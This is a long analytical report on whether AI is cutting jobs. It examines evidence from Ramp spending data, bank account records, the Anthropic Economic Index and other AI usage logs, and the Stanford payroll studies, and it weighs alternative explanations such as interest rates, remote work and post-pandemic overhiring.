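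"Entry-level" in this study also refers to a job's seniority, not the worker's age. Revelio ranks jobs on a seven-point scale, and the two lowest ranks, or entry-level jobs, make up about 42 percent of the staff at adopting firms. A 45-year-old receptionist could be in this group. Heavy adopters could therefore hire more entry-level staff while employing fewer people aged 22 to 25, so the 12 percent increase does not refute the Stanford finding.

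### Do growing firms buy AI, or does AI make firms grow?

A firm may buy AI because it is growing. Venture capital investors had backed 34 percent of the adopters but only 9.5 percent of the firms that never adopted, and Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* reports that a firm's funding predicts adoption better than its sector does. Suppose a startup raises $5 million in March, then in April buys coding tools for its programmers and starts recruiting ten more people. A similar startup in the same sector does all of this a year later, with the same intensity of AI spending, so the study could use it as a comparison for the first. The first startup's hiring would then count as an effect of AI, although the investment paid for both the AI and the new staff.

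Comparing early with late adopters removes differences between firms that eventually buy AI and firms that never do, but not the effect of something that happens to a firm just before it buys AI. The preferred estimates control only for sector, so they don't account for when a firm raised money.

Comparing headcount trends before adoption provides a partial check, as it did in the freelance studies. The difference in trends between early and later adopters was statistically significant in 3 of the 11 months tested for heavy adopters, and in none for light adopters. If the months were independent, chance alone would produce three or more significant differences only about 1.5 percent of the time. But a firm with unusually high headcount in May usually has it in June too, so the months aren't independent, and chance is a more likely explanation than that figure suggests.

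Some results for heavy adopters passed every check, including the growth in sales, customer service and entry-level engineering staff. So did the 13.4 percent rise in headcount at information firms, which include software and media companies, but no other sector had a significant increase. The failed checks therefore cast doubt on the headline number without invalidating the whole study. Passing the checks doesn't rule out the funding explanation, because a startup that raises money and buys AI in the same month would show no unusual growth beforehand.

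Growth can also affect which firms count as heavy adopters. The study divides three months of AI spending by the number of employees before adoption. A firm with 20 employees that buys everyone a $20 monthly subscription spends $20 per employee each month. If it almost immediately grows to 30 employees and buys subscriptions for the new hires too, it spends $600 a month, or $30 for each of the original 20 employees. It then looks like a heavier user of AI, although it still spends $20 per person. This probably accounts for little of the result, since estimated headcount was only 2 percent higher after three months. But a firm might also buy AI in advance for people it plans to hire.

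Using online profiles to count employees creates a similar problem. Suppose a startup has 20 employees, but only 10 have listed it as their employer when it adopts AI. If it spends $400 a month on AI, the study would record $40 per employee instead of $20. When the other 10 update their profiles, the startup's headcount would appear to double even if it hired no one. The two errors reinforce each other because the same undercount makes the firm look like a heavy adopter and then makes it appear to grow.

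Revelio gives more weight to profiles of workers in groups less likely to have one, and Kharazian and colleagues ended their data in February 2026 to reduce the effect of late updates. Weighting works better for a whole economy than for one small firm. If some workers' profiles each count as two people, a single new one would raise a 27-person firm's headcount by 7 percent. The study also drops any month in which a firm has fewer than five employees or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp. A startup that shrinks from eight people to four disappears from the sample, while one that grows from eight to twelve stays in. The rule applies to early and later adopters, so it doesn't necessarily inflate the estimate, but it leaves out some of the worst outcomes.

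Using payroll payments instead of the profiles would remove much of this uncertainty, and JPMorgan Chase has such records. JPMorganChase Institute's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks small firms' payments for AI services from 2019 to 2025, and the JPMorganChase Center for Economic Intelligence (2026) tracks small firms' payroll payments and AI purchases. The bank could check whether a firm's wage bill rose after it started buying AI, although raises or bonuses can also increase a wage bill.

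The bank's records would have the same problem, because growing firms are more likely to choose AI. Many new firms are adding staff simply because they are new, and newer firms have started paying for AI sooner. Among small businesses founded in 2025, 10 percent were paying for AI within six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach that level, according to JPMorganChase Institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI*.

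### When adopters take work from their rivals

Even if AI caused the heavy adopters to grow, total employment could still have fallen. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the Stanford payroll economists, replied to the June study that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters" (Herrera 2026, *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*).

Suppose two accounting firms have 50 employees each. One uses AI to lower its prices and wins clients from the other. It grows by 10 percent, to 55 people, while its rival shrinks by 20 percent, to 40, so the two firms together lose five jobs. If the rival buys AI later, the study would include it in the comparison group, compare the adopter's 10 percent gain with the rival's 20 percent loss, and estimate an effect of 30 percentage points. Competition can therefore make the estimate larger while reducing total employment.

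Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Herrera that the study found neither job gains nor broad job losses outside the fast-growing heavy adopters. This is somewhat reassuring about the firms in the sample, but a rival that lost clients to an adopter may not be a Ramp customer. To check for job losses at such rivals, researchers would need total employment in each industry and region, including firms that never bought AI and firms that closed. If jobs grew more slowly where AI spending rose fastest, adopters' gains would probably have come partly at other firms' expense.

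Executives surveyed by Barrero and colleagues predicted that AI would reduce their firms' headcount by 1.2 percent over three years. The researchers think these forecasts are too pessimistic about jobs overall, because they exclude firms that don't exist yet and any extra demand from people made richer by AI. Young firms may be hiring with the help of AI while established firms plan small cuts, which would fit both the survey and Ramp's data.

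The study supports only the claim that a group of small, mostly technology-related firms grew after they started buying AI. Kharazian announced it in a newsletter headlined *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026), though the subtitle added "no promises on your specific job". Stevens was more careful in the January study, saying that his evidence about individual firms did not show what would happen to the total number of jobs. Ramp's summary of that study still predicted that AI would create more roles than it destroyed, but the payment data do not show this.

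### Household bank accounts

Banks could track job loss through workers' accounts. When an employee loses her job, her regular paycheck stops arriving. If she claims unemployment benefits, those payments appear a few weeks later. When she finds work, paychecks from her new employer begin. A payroll processor can't track her if her new employer uses a different processor, but her bank can still see how long she went without pay and how her new pay compares with her old pay.

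Two large banks already use such records to follow the economy. JPMorganChase Institute's *Household Finances Pulse through May 2025* (2025) uses the accounts of 4.7 million households to study savings and cash balances. Bank of America Institute's *The Institute Employment Report* (2026) estimates job growth from the number of customer accounts that receive a paycheck, and adjusts for the bank's customer base growing faster or slower than the population. It estimated that jobs grew by 1.5 percent in the year to August 2026.

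The bank also counts households that receive unemployment benefits. In December 2025 their number was about 10 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bank of America Institute, but in August 2026 it was barely different from a year earlier. This count adds little to the official weekly claims data, and both miss most freelancers.

Paycheck data could reveal more than benefits data, since it also covers people who never file a claim. The bank identifies customers who change employers and compares their pay in the first three months of the new job with their pay in the same months a year earlier. In July 2026, the typical raise was 12.5 percent. If people leaving customer service jobs began taking pay cuts or going longer without a paycheck, that could be an early sign of displacement.

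No published study appears to have used household accounts to look for job losses from AI. Bank of America's August report has no breakdown by occupation. The bank published a separate report on AI and jobs, but the exposure figures Fortune (2026) quotes from it come from the International Labor Organization, not customers' accounts. The organization estimates that AI could automate 2.3 percent of jobs worldwide and assist workers in another 13 percent.

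The main obstacle is that a deposit usually identifies the employer but not the worker's occupation. A hospital, for example, pays its nurses and its billing clerks from the same payroll. A paycheck can also stop because someone retires, takes unpaid leave or moves to another bank. The estimates can also change considerably after they are published. The Bank of America Institute first estimated annual job growth in April 2026 at 1.9 percent, but revised it to 1.0 percent a month later (Bank of America Institute, 2026). An error of that size in a national total would hide any plausible effect of AI on one occupation.

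Payment records show freelancers' income, but that income is irregular. Among the customers with gig income that the Bank of America Institute (2026) identified in June 2026, nearly half had earned it in only one month of the past year. Because many of these workers have long gaps between payments, another month without income is weak evidence that AI has taken their work.

Bank account data might be most useful for finding young people who were never hired, whom layoff data miss. A bank normally knows a graduate's age and can see that no employer is paying her. Each month, it could publish the share of its 23-year-old customers who receive a regular paycheck and compare it with the share among 40-year-olds. The comparison would not show whether AI was responsible, and the bank would have to separate students from job seekers. But it would count the people a hiring slowdown hurts first, including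 those who would have worked for employers that aren't ADP or Ramp customers.

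## Do records of AI use predict which jobs will shrink?

Payment records can show that a firm bought AI, but not what its staff did with it. AI developers can find that out from their own logs. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published summaries of its logs as the Anthropic Economic Index, which estimates how much people use its model, Claude, for the tasks of each occupation. In ADP's payroll data, young workers' employment has fallen furthest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. But much of that fall came before Anthropic published any usage data, and no study has yet shown that the logs could have predicted it.

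### How a chat becomes a statistic

Suppose a bookkeeper at a plumbing company gives Claude a list of 30 overdue invoices and asks it to write a reminder to each customer. She reads the drafts, asks for a friendlier tone and sends the revised versions.

The bookkeeper's conversation counts only if it is in Anthropic's sample. *Learning curves* (2026), the March edition of the index, uses a sample of a million conversations from both Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, and its programming interface (API) over one week in February. The API data includes only requests that developers send directly to Anthropic, so if her accounting software reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud Vertex, two cloud services that resell it, her work isn't in the index. If the software connects directly but sends each invoice separately, one afternoon's work could become 30 records.

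Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) explains that the company then removes identifying details from the transcript and has Claude answer set questions about it, such as whether the conversation was for work. Researchers see totals rather than individual conversations, which protects the bookkeeper's customers but makes it hard for anyone to notice if Claude has misread her request. The published data omits tasks that come up too rarely.

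The next step is to match the conversation to one of O*NET's task descriptions. The reminders could match a bill collector's task of notifying customers about overdue accounts, or a more general task of writing letters. Outside accounts of the matching differ. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes software that picks the task description closest in meaning to the conversation, while *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes Claude sorting conversations into a three-level hierarchy of tasks.

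Matching can be very loose. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which applies a similar approach to a public collection of chats, prints its instructions to the model, which were to be "INCLUSIVE" and to accept a chat about a chemical equilibrium constant as a match for calculating amounts of chemicals. A student's homework could therefore count as a laboratory technician's work.

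Anthropic doesn't use those instructions, but chat data from other companies have a similar problem. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat logs with a nationally representative survey that asked workers which tasks they use AI for. According to Yin and Ogut's summary of the results, more than 15 percent of chats in OpenAI's data fell under editing written materials or documents, but only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that list this task. If a nurse tidies up a memo with ChatGPT, the chat counts toward the total for editors. The correlation between the survey and chat measures was below 0.4.

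Finally, Claude labels how the user worked with it. Anthropic has five types of interaction and groups them into two categories:

| Category | Type | What the bookkeeper might do |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Ask for the reminders and send them |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Ask for the reminders, then for a friendlier tone |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Work through several versions of a reminder with Claude |
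| Augmentation | Validation | Write a reminder herself and have Claude check it |
| Augmentation | Learning | Ask how debt collection works |

The bookkeeper's actual request was a feedback loop, so it counts as automation. If Claude matched it to the bill collector's task, bill collectors now look slightly more automated, although none was involved. The bookkeeper still has her job, and the company may never have sent reminders before.

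Anthropic's own survey of Claude users suggests that such mismatches are common. In its June 2026 report, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but tasks matched to management occupations made up only 4 percent of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for a lot of work that the index counts under other occupations. OpenAI also found in a 2026 report that people use AI for work outside their usual role, such as when a marketer fixes a website without waiting for a developer.

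### From 43 percent automation to 77

The first edition of the index, in early 2025, classified 57 percent of use as augmentation and 43 percent as automation, according to Empirical Economics of AI, a collection of research notes. That edition left out API customers and Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, so it missed most of the ways a company would build AI into its operations.

The September 2025 edition added data on API use. Anthropic (2025) reported that automation accounted for 77 percent of business use there, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. API use tends to look like automation however the answer is used, because software normally sends a model an instruction and takes the answer without replying. The difference therefore doesn't establish that businesses are replacing people while consumers collaborate with the model. For example, a program that drafts replies for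 a call center could send Claude the same request whether the drafts go straight to customers or to an agent who rewrites half of them.

Anthropic reported that augmentation made up just over half of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, while automation still dominated API use. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that API automation had "decreased sharply", but the main text does not give the size of the fall or a reason for it.

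One possible reason is a change in the mix of traffic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had grown to a large share of the API sample. Suppose 80 percent of ordinary API traffic is automation but only 50 percent of Claude Code traffic is. If Claude Code grows from 20 to 60 percent of the sample, overall automation falls from 74 to 62 percent, even though nobody has changed how they work. Claude Code also splits a programmer's job into many small calls, and the index labels each as a separate task.

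Classification may also have played a part. The same report's introduction says that augmentation in the API increased only "slightly". If automation fell sharply and augmentation rose slightly, more conversations must have fallen into neither category, which would suggest that the classifier handled new kinds of use poorly. However, Anthropic also describes coding work moving from Claude.ai to "more automated workflows" in the API, and says that the share of sales outreach and automated trading tasks had at least doubled. The report doesn't provide enough information to tell how much of the fall came from changes in use and how much from changes in measurement. Anyone who had taken the 77 percent as a warning of job losses would therefore have had no sound reason to take the fall as good news.

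The June 2026 edition, which appears to be the latest, changed the method again, from seven-day samples to continuous sampling. A single week can be unusual. The February sample coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and with student holidays in some countries. Partly as a result, coursework's share of Claude.ai conversations fell from 19 to 12 percent between November and February. With continuous sampling, Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A weekly sample in mid-April would therefore have made tax preparers look far more exposed to AI than one taken in May.

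The June edition also classifies what Claude produces, such as a report, a recipe or an app, and shows that people work differently depending on which Claude product they use. The typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A writer who has only switched from chat to Claude Code may therefore appear to have automated her job.

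Anthropic's survey, launched in April 2026, links the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. The respondents aren't representative of workers in general, since about 30 percent had computer or mathematical jobs and only 12 percent were women. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. That doesn't fit the simple idea that automated use comes before job loss, but the sample was unlikely to include anyone who had already lost a job and stopped using Claude.

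Respondents worried more about others' jobs than their own. Over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year. Payroll data can test this forecast. So far, the data show that employers are hiring fewer young workers, but young workers are not leaving their jobs at a higher rate.

### Observed exposure

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, scores each occupation from the usage data. The usual exposure scores estimate which tasks a language model could do, and this one, called "observed exposure," measures how many of those tasks people already use Claude for at work.

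A task counts only if a language model could at least halve the time it takes and people use Claude for it often enough in their work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and augmentation, where the user and Claude do the task together, gets half weight. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Suppose an insurance clerk spends 50 percent of her time on a task that Claude users fully automate, 30 percent on one they do together with Claude and 20 percent on one for which nobody uses Claude. Her occupation would score 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

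Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Computer and mathematical occupations as a whole scored 33 percent, although language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of their tasks.

Massenkoff and McCrory then used the household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest exposure and the 30 percent who had none. They found no significant change in the gap since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that the comparison could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3 percent, so the comparison should detect a white-collar version of the Great Recession, which doubled unemployment, but it might miss a smaller increase.

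The study also tracked how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs, because unemployment figures can miss people who never got a first job. About 2 percent started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and this rate stayed steady. The rate of entry into the most exposed occupations averaged 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. This fall was "just barely" statistically significant, and there was no such fall among older workers. The result agrees in direction with the evidence from ADP and state records, but it comes from the same small survey, in which narrow groups are hard to follow.

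The score's link to official job projections is weak evidence that it predicts future employment, because those projections are themselves forecasts rather than records of job losses. For every 10 percentage points more observed exposure, an occupation's projected growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The theoretical exposure score has no such relationship, so adding usage data made a difference. But Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official projections added little predictive value beyond assuming that earlier trends would continue.

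### Different customers, different exposed jobs

Microsoft's measure predates Anthropic's. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used about 200,000 conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. They matched each to O*NET's work activities, which are broader than tasks and shared by many occupations, and separated the user's goal from what the AI did. If a mechanic asks why an engine misfires, his goal is to diagnose a fault, but the AI's action is to explain or advise. Their score also reflects whether Copilot completed the activity and how much of it the AI could handle. The score shows where AI is useful, not where employers need fewer people. A later Microsoft study, by Counts and colleagues (2026), examines how workplace use of Microsoft 365 Copilot varies by occupation and industry.

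OpenAI's 2025 study also matched about a million ChatGPT conversations to work activities. Its newer study, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), combined records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations, with users' job titles. This avoids guessing people's jobs from their requests, though some titles were missing. The main sample covered 1,764 organizations and 17 million messages, sent six months after each organization signed up.

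Early-career workers sent many more messages to AI than their senior colleagues did. This could mean AI is helping beginners, or that it can do much of what beginners are hired to do. If a firm then stops hiring beginners, its recorded AI use might fall because it has fewer of its heaviest users.

Google's first report of this kind used nearly 15 million interactions with its AI products in April 2026. Gemini activity appeared in 68 percent of occupations, but in the median occupation with recorded use, only 21 percent of tasks passed Google's threshold, according to TechInformed. Bick and colleagues report a similar pattern from their survey in a column for the St. Louis Fed (2026). In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but less than 3 percent of tasks have at least half of workers using AI for them.

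A score based on one company's logs depends heavily on who its customers are. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of API use, but only 3.4 percent of US jobs. Food preparation accounted for 0.7 percent of those conversations and 8.8 percent of jobs.

To test how much this matters, Yin and Ogut rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's score with different sources of usage data, then used each version to estimate how employment changed in exposed occupations after 2022. With the earliest Claude.ai data, a typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation) was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower. With the latest data, it was 0.22 points lower. Both estimates used the same workers, statistical method and years, ending in 2024, so the difference came only from the conversations used to build the score.

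Switching from Claude.ai to API data reversed the sign of the estimate, but the API results were not statistically significant, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the change in size. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the scores to match the occupational makeup of the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 42 percent for Copilot and by 93 percent for Anthropic's combined score, leaving the Anthropic estimate indistinguishable from zero.

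This adjustment may go too far. It removes all of programmers' extra use of Claude as a quirk of Anthropic's customer base, but programmers use Claude a lot partly because it is good at programming, which is a real sign of exposure. Statistical assistants, who had been among the most exposed occupations, fell 340 places after the adjustment, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers rose to the top. If a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund followed the unadjusted ranking, 39 percent of the money would go to occupations that the adjusted ranking did not identify as exposed.

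### Automation and young workers' jobs

The Stanford payroll study provides the most direct test of whether usage data line up with job losses. Its August 2026 revision uses three measures from Anthropic's index for each occupation: how much people use Claude for the occupation's tasks, how much of that use is automation, and how much is complementary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put all three into one regression and compared them with changes in employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

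| Age group | Employment change per standard deviation of automation | Per standard deviation of complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (not significant) |
| 31–34 | −1.7% (not significant) | +1.4% (not significant) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

If two occupations have the same overall and complementary use of Claude but automation one standard deviation apart, the estimate implies that young workers' employment growth is about 10 percentage points lower in the more automated one. For example, if employment grew by 5 percent in the less automated occupation, it would have fallen by about 5 percent in the other. The margin of error for this difference runs from roughly 6 to 13 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

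The estimates above use the March 2025 release of the index. With data pooled from three later releases, the figure for young workers was 8.4 percent, close to the first. This is reassuring, given how much the index had changed. The link with complementary use among young workers turned slightly negative but remained insignificant. (If automation really does matter this much more, Massenkoff and McCrory's half weight for augmentation may be too high.)

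The finding also doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by Microsoft's Copilot score or by four other exposure measures, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent. But those measures don't separate automation from complementary use, so they can't confirm the most interesting part of the result, that the two are linked to different employment trends.

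A weakness of that part is that occupations with low automation scores often have hardly any Claude use. The average occupation accounted for 0.05 percent of conversations in the lowest automation group and 0.73 percent in the highest. The automation score may therefore partly separate office jobs from the rest. Controlling for overall use should remove some of this, and the results were similar without the occupations that use Claude least. Other differences between, say, customer service and nursing could still affect the results.

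The study's comparison of states agrees with its comparison of occupations but adds little evidence. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell most in the states with the heaviest use of Claude and least in those with the lightest. But Anthropic finds that Claude use is higher in places with more knowledge workers, and the fall was also steepest in the West, so the pattern could partly reflect differences between regional job markets.

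The states' rankings come from February 2026, more than three years after the employment comparison begins. Differences between states had been shrinking, with the top five states' share of per-person use falling from 30 to 24 percent in the six months to February. The 2026 rankings therefore may not show where firms were using AI in 2023, when the gap among young workers began to open.

The comparison of occupations has the same timing problem. The employment change covers 43 months, 28 of which had passed by March 2025. The later releases are even less useful for testing a prediction, because they describe AI use near the end of the period. The study shows that occupations with more automated use had lost more young workers, but not that the automated use came first.

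The AI use could have come after the fall in employment. Suppose an insurer stops hiring junior analysts in 2023 because interest rates have risen. The senior analysts now have to write the routine summaries themselves, and in 2025 they start giving them to Claude. The index would record automation in an occupation that had lost young workers, and the correlation would be the same as if Claude had replaced the junior analysts.

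To test whether usage data can forecast job losses, researchers could fix each occupation's usage score at its March 2025 value and see whether it predicts employment changes after that month. The score would also have to predict better than a simple forecast that each occupation's earlier trend continues. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was already falling, so a score that only identified those jobs would look successful even if it added nothing to the trend forecast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have run this test, and they explicitly avoid making predictions.

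### From AI use to headcount

Even if AI use predicted past job losses, it might not predict future ones, because the volume of use can change for reasons unrelated to jobs. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, according to Chatterji and colleagues. It rose nearly fourfold even among organizations that had signed up by June 2025. Some of that growth must be new work, but a lower price could also increase usage. A retailer that used AI to summarize one in ten customer complaints might start summarizing all of them, which would raise its usage tenfold without affecting anyone's job.

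When AI use is measured by the amount of text, the result also depends on the type of output. In Anthropic's data, building an app takes more than three times as much text as the median conversation, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth as much. If a user switched from asking for explanations to building apps, her measured use could rise about 15-fold even if she had the same number of conversations. Counting conversations avoids this problem, but it gives an hour of programming the same weight as a question about a recipe.

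Usage data also miss work that AI creates. O*NET lists the tasks of existing occupations, so the index can't classify new jobs well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes employees spending time on "meta-work", which includes monitoring AI agents and building tools to track them. Matching this work to an older programming task would make it look as if AI were taking over a programmer's work, when it is partly new work for people.

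The largest gap is the lack of a link to employers. Anthropic's public data don't show which firms the users work for, or whether those firms later hired fewer people. OpenAI has come closer, because Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the financial records of more than 400 US public companies and calculated messages per employee. Their four main findings cover who uses the product and for what, but not whether employment changed afterwards. With several years of such data, they could check whether heavy use came before a fall in headcount. However, the financial records would give only total staff, so growth elsewhere could easily hide a cut in junior hiring.

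Interviews can explain why a vacancy stayed empty, which usage logs and payroll files don't record. For *Working with AI* (November 2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which matches the payroll records. Anthropic chose whom to interview and what to publish, and interviews at 58 of its customers can't show how common this pattern is.

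Anthropic is one of the few employers with public data on both its AI use and its hiring. By August 2026, its AI agents were working about six hours for every hour its employees worked, and the junior share of its technical hiring had fallen. A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer junior hires. If a company went from hiring 100 people, 30 of them juniors, to hiring 300, 60 of them juniors, the junior share would fall from 30 to 20 percent while the number of juniors hired doubled.

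## Can the data separate AI from other causes?

Young people may be struggling to find work in AI-exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and the right response depends on the reason. If high interest rates made firms stop recruiting, hiring should recover as rates fall. If remote work made beginners harder to train, employers can manage them differently. A retraining program for people displaced by AI would do little in either case, and might steer students away from jobs that were about to come back.

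The Stanford economists used ADP's payroll data to test several rival explanations. They compared occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in some other respect. The table shows how much less employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers firms that used ADP from January 2018 onward.

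| Held constant | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.179 | 0.036 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | 0.041 |
| Remote work | −0.152 | 0.046 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −0.091 | 0.053 |
| All three | −0.080 | 0.057 |

With all three held constant, the gap shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 8 and is no longer statistically significant. But the 95 percent range for the 8-point estimate runs from 19 points lower to 3 points higher, so the data are consistent with both no gap and the full original gap. The control for interest rates is also unreliable because the data behind it are poor.

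### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined 238 million US job postings and found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The two economists, who work for Google, doubt that companies could have replaced staff with AI quickly enough to explain the payroll data. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies.

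They argue that exposed occupations are sensitive to interest rates because of the industries that employ people in them. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Postings for exposed jobs also fell more than other postings in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

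A hiring freeze also shrinks the youngest age group automatically. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire nobody and lay off nobody for a year, no 22-year-olds will be left, and the group aged 22 to 25 will have shrunk by 25 percent. Older groups will stay the same size because younger workers age into them. On a payroll chart, employers would appear to have turned against young workers, although they had treated every age alike. In the posting data, vacancies for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations did fall roughly in parallel.

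This arithmetic explains why a freeze hits the young hardest, but not why the freeze was deeper in exposed occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that interest rates were responsible. It uses unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each occupation was claiming benefits. In exposed occupations, this risk began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's launch. It is normally well below the risk in less exposed occupations, but the gap narrowed as the Fed raised rates. ChatGPT's launch appeared to have a large effect when the researchers left interest rates out of their model, but the effect disappeared when they included them.

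But unemployment risk in exposed jobs was unusually low in early 2022, so part of the rise was a return to normal. After ChatGPT's launch, the risk was comparable to its level before the pandemic. Benefit claims also miss people who never got a first job, so Frank and colleagues examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. The same graduates were also falling behind in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a problem broader than AI exposure.

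The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied to the interest rate argument in February 2026 in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. Holding rate sensitivity constant therefore barely changes their estimate.

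This reply is weaker than it looks because its measure of rate sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The measure could easily miss a software startup that stopped hiring in 2022 because investors had become cautious. Better evidence is that the gap among young workers kept widening until at least June 2026, even after rates stopped rising and then fell.

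SIEPR concludes that other factors plausibly drove the decline around 2022, and that AI was a more plausible cause by 2024, when models had improved and adoption had grown. This fits the Stanford economists' own strictest comparison, in which the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose that employers are hiring fewer beginners because so many people now work from home. In their model, a junior employee takes up senior colleagues' time but becomes more useful to the firm by learning. If remote work makes supervision harder and learning slower, an experienced recruit becomes better value. They cite research in which software engineers who worked near their colleagues received 18.3 percent more feedback.

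Remote work and AI affect largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both, and janitors and electricians near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. A study that looks only at AI exposure could therefore attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

To separate AI from remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyzed each kind of exposure separately, the junior share of new hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one. Remote work still predicted the decline when they analyzed both together, but the estimate for AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

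Lambert and Schindler also tested whether employers that offered remote work later hired fewer juniors. They matched firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, then compared those whose job ads had offered remote or hybrid work in 2021–22 with those whose ads had not. From 2023 to 2025, the junior share of hires fell more at the firms that had offered it. They could not run the same test for AI because they had no comparable record of which firms had adopted it.

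When two causes overlap this much, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that researchers measure better. The remote work measure records what employers offered, while the AI measure is a judgment about what a language model could do. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure alone explains 14 percent of the variation in observed AI adoption across occupations, compared with almost 60 percent for an index that also considers whether AI is worth its cost relative to a worker. Lambert and Schindler simulated the effect of measurement error and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. The 14 percent figure suggests that the measure may be very inaccurate, though not necessarily enough to account for their finding.

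When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's records and accounted for remote work, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young workers' share of hires. The two studies may disagree partly because Lambert and Schindler define "junior" by the rank of the job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by the worker's age. Remote work also can't directly explain why young workers' employment in ADP's data grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people generally can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

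Remote work and AI may also work together. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate pieces and put routine office tasks into a form that machines can read. For example, a manager who used to explain tasks in person might have begun writing them out for remote staff, and a model could later follow the same instructions. In that case, holding remote work constant would remove some of AI's effect from the estimate.

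Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on the labor market. They see their result as cause for optimism because employers can learn to supervise and train remote beginners better.

### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Employers in exposed fields may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A US tax change that year also made developers more expensive, because companies had to spread the deduction for their salaries over five years. Frank and colleagues list overhiring and the tax change as possible causes. But the payroll result persists when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, so a correction confined to technology can't explain it.

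A broader correction could have affected all office work. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–19, partly because the lockdowns hurt exposed jobs less. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to its 2018–19 level by about November 2022 and then dropping another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction alone would have stopped at the 2018–19 level.

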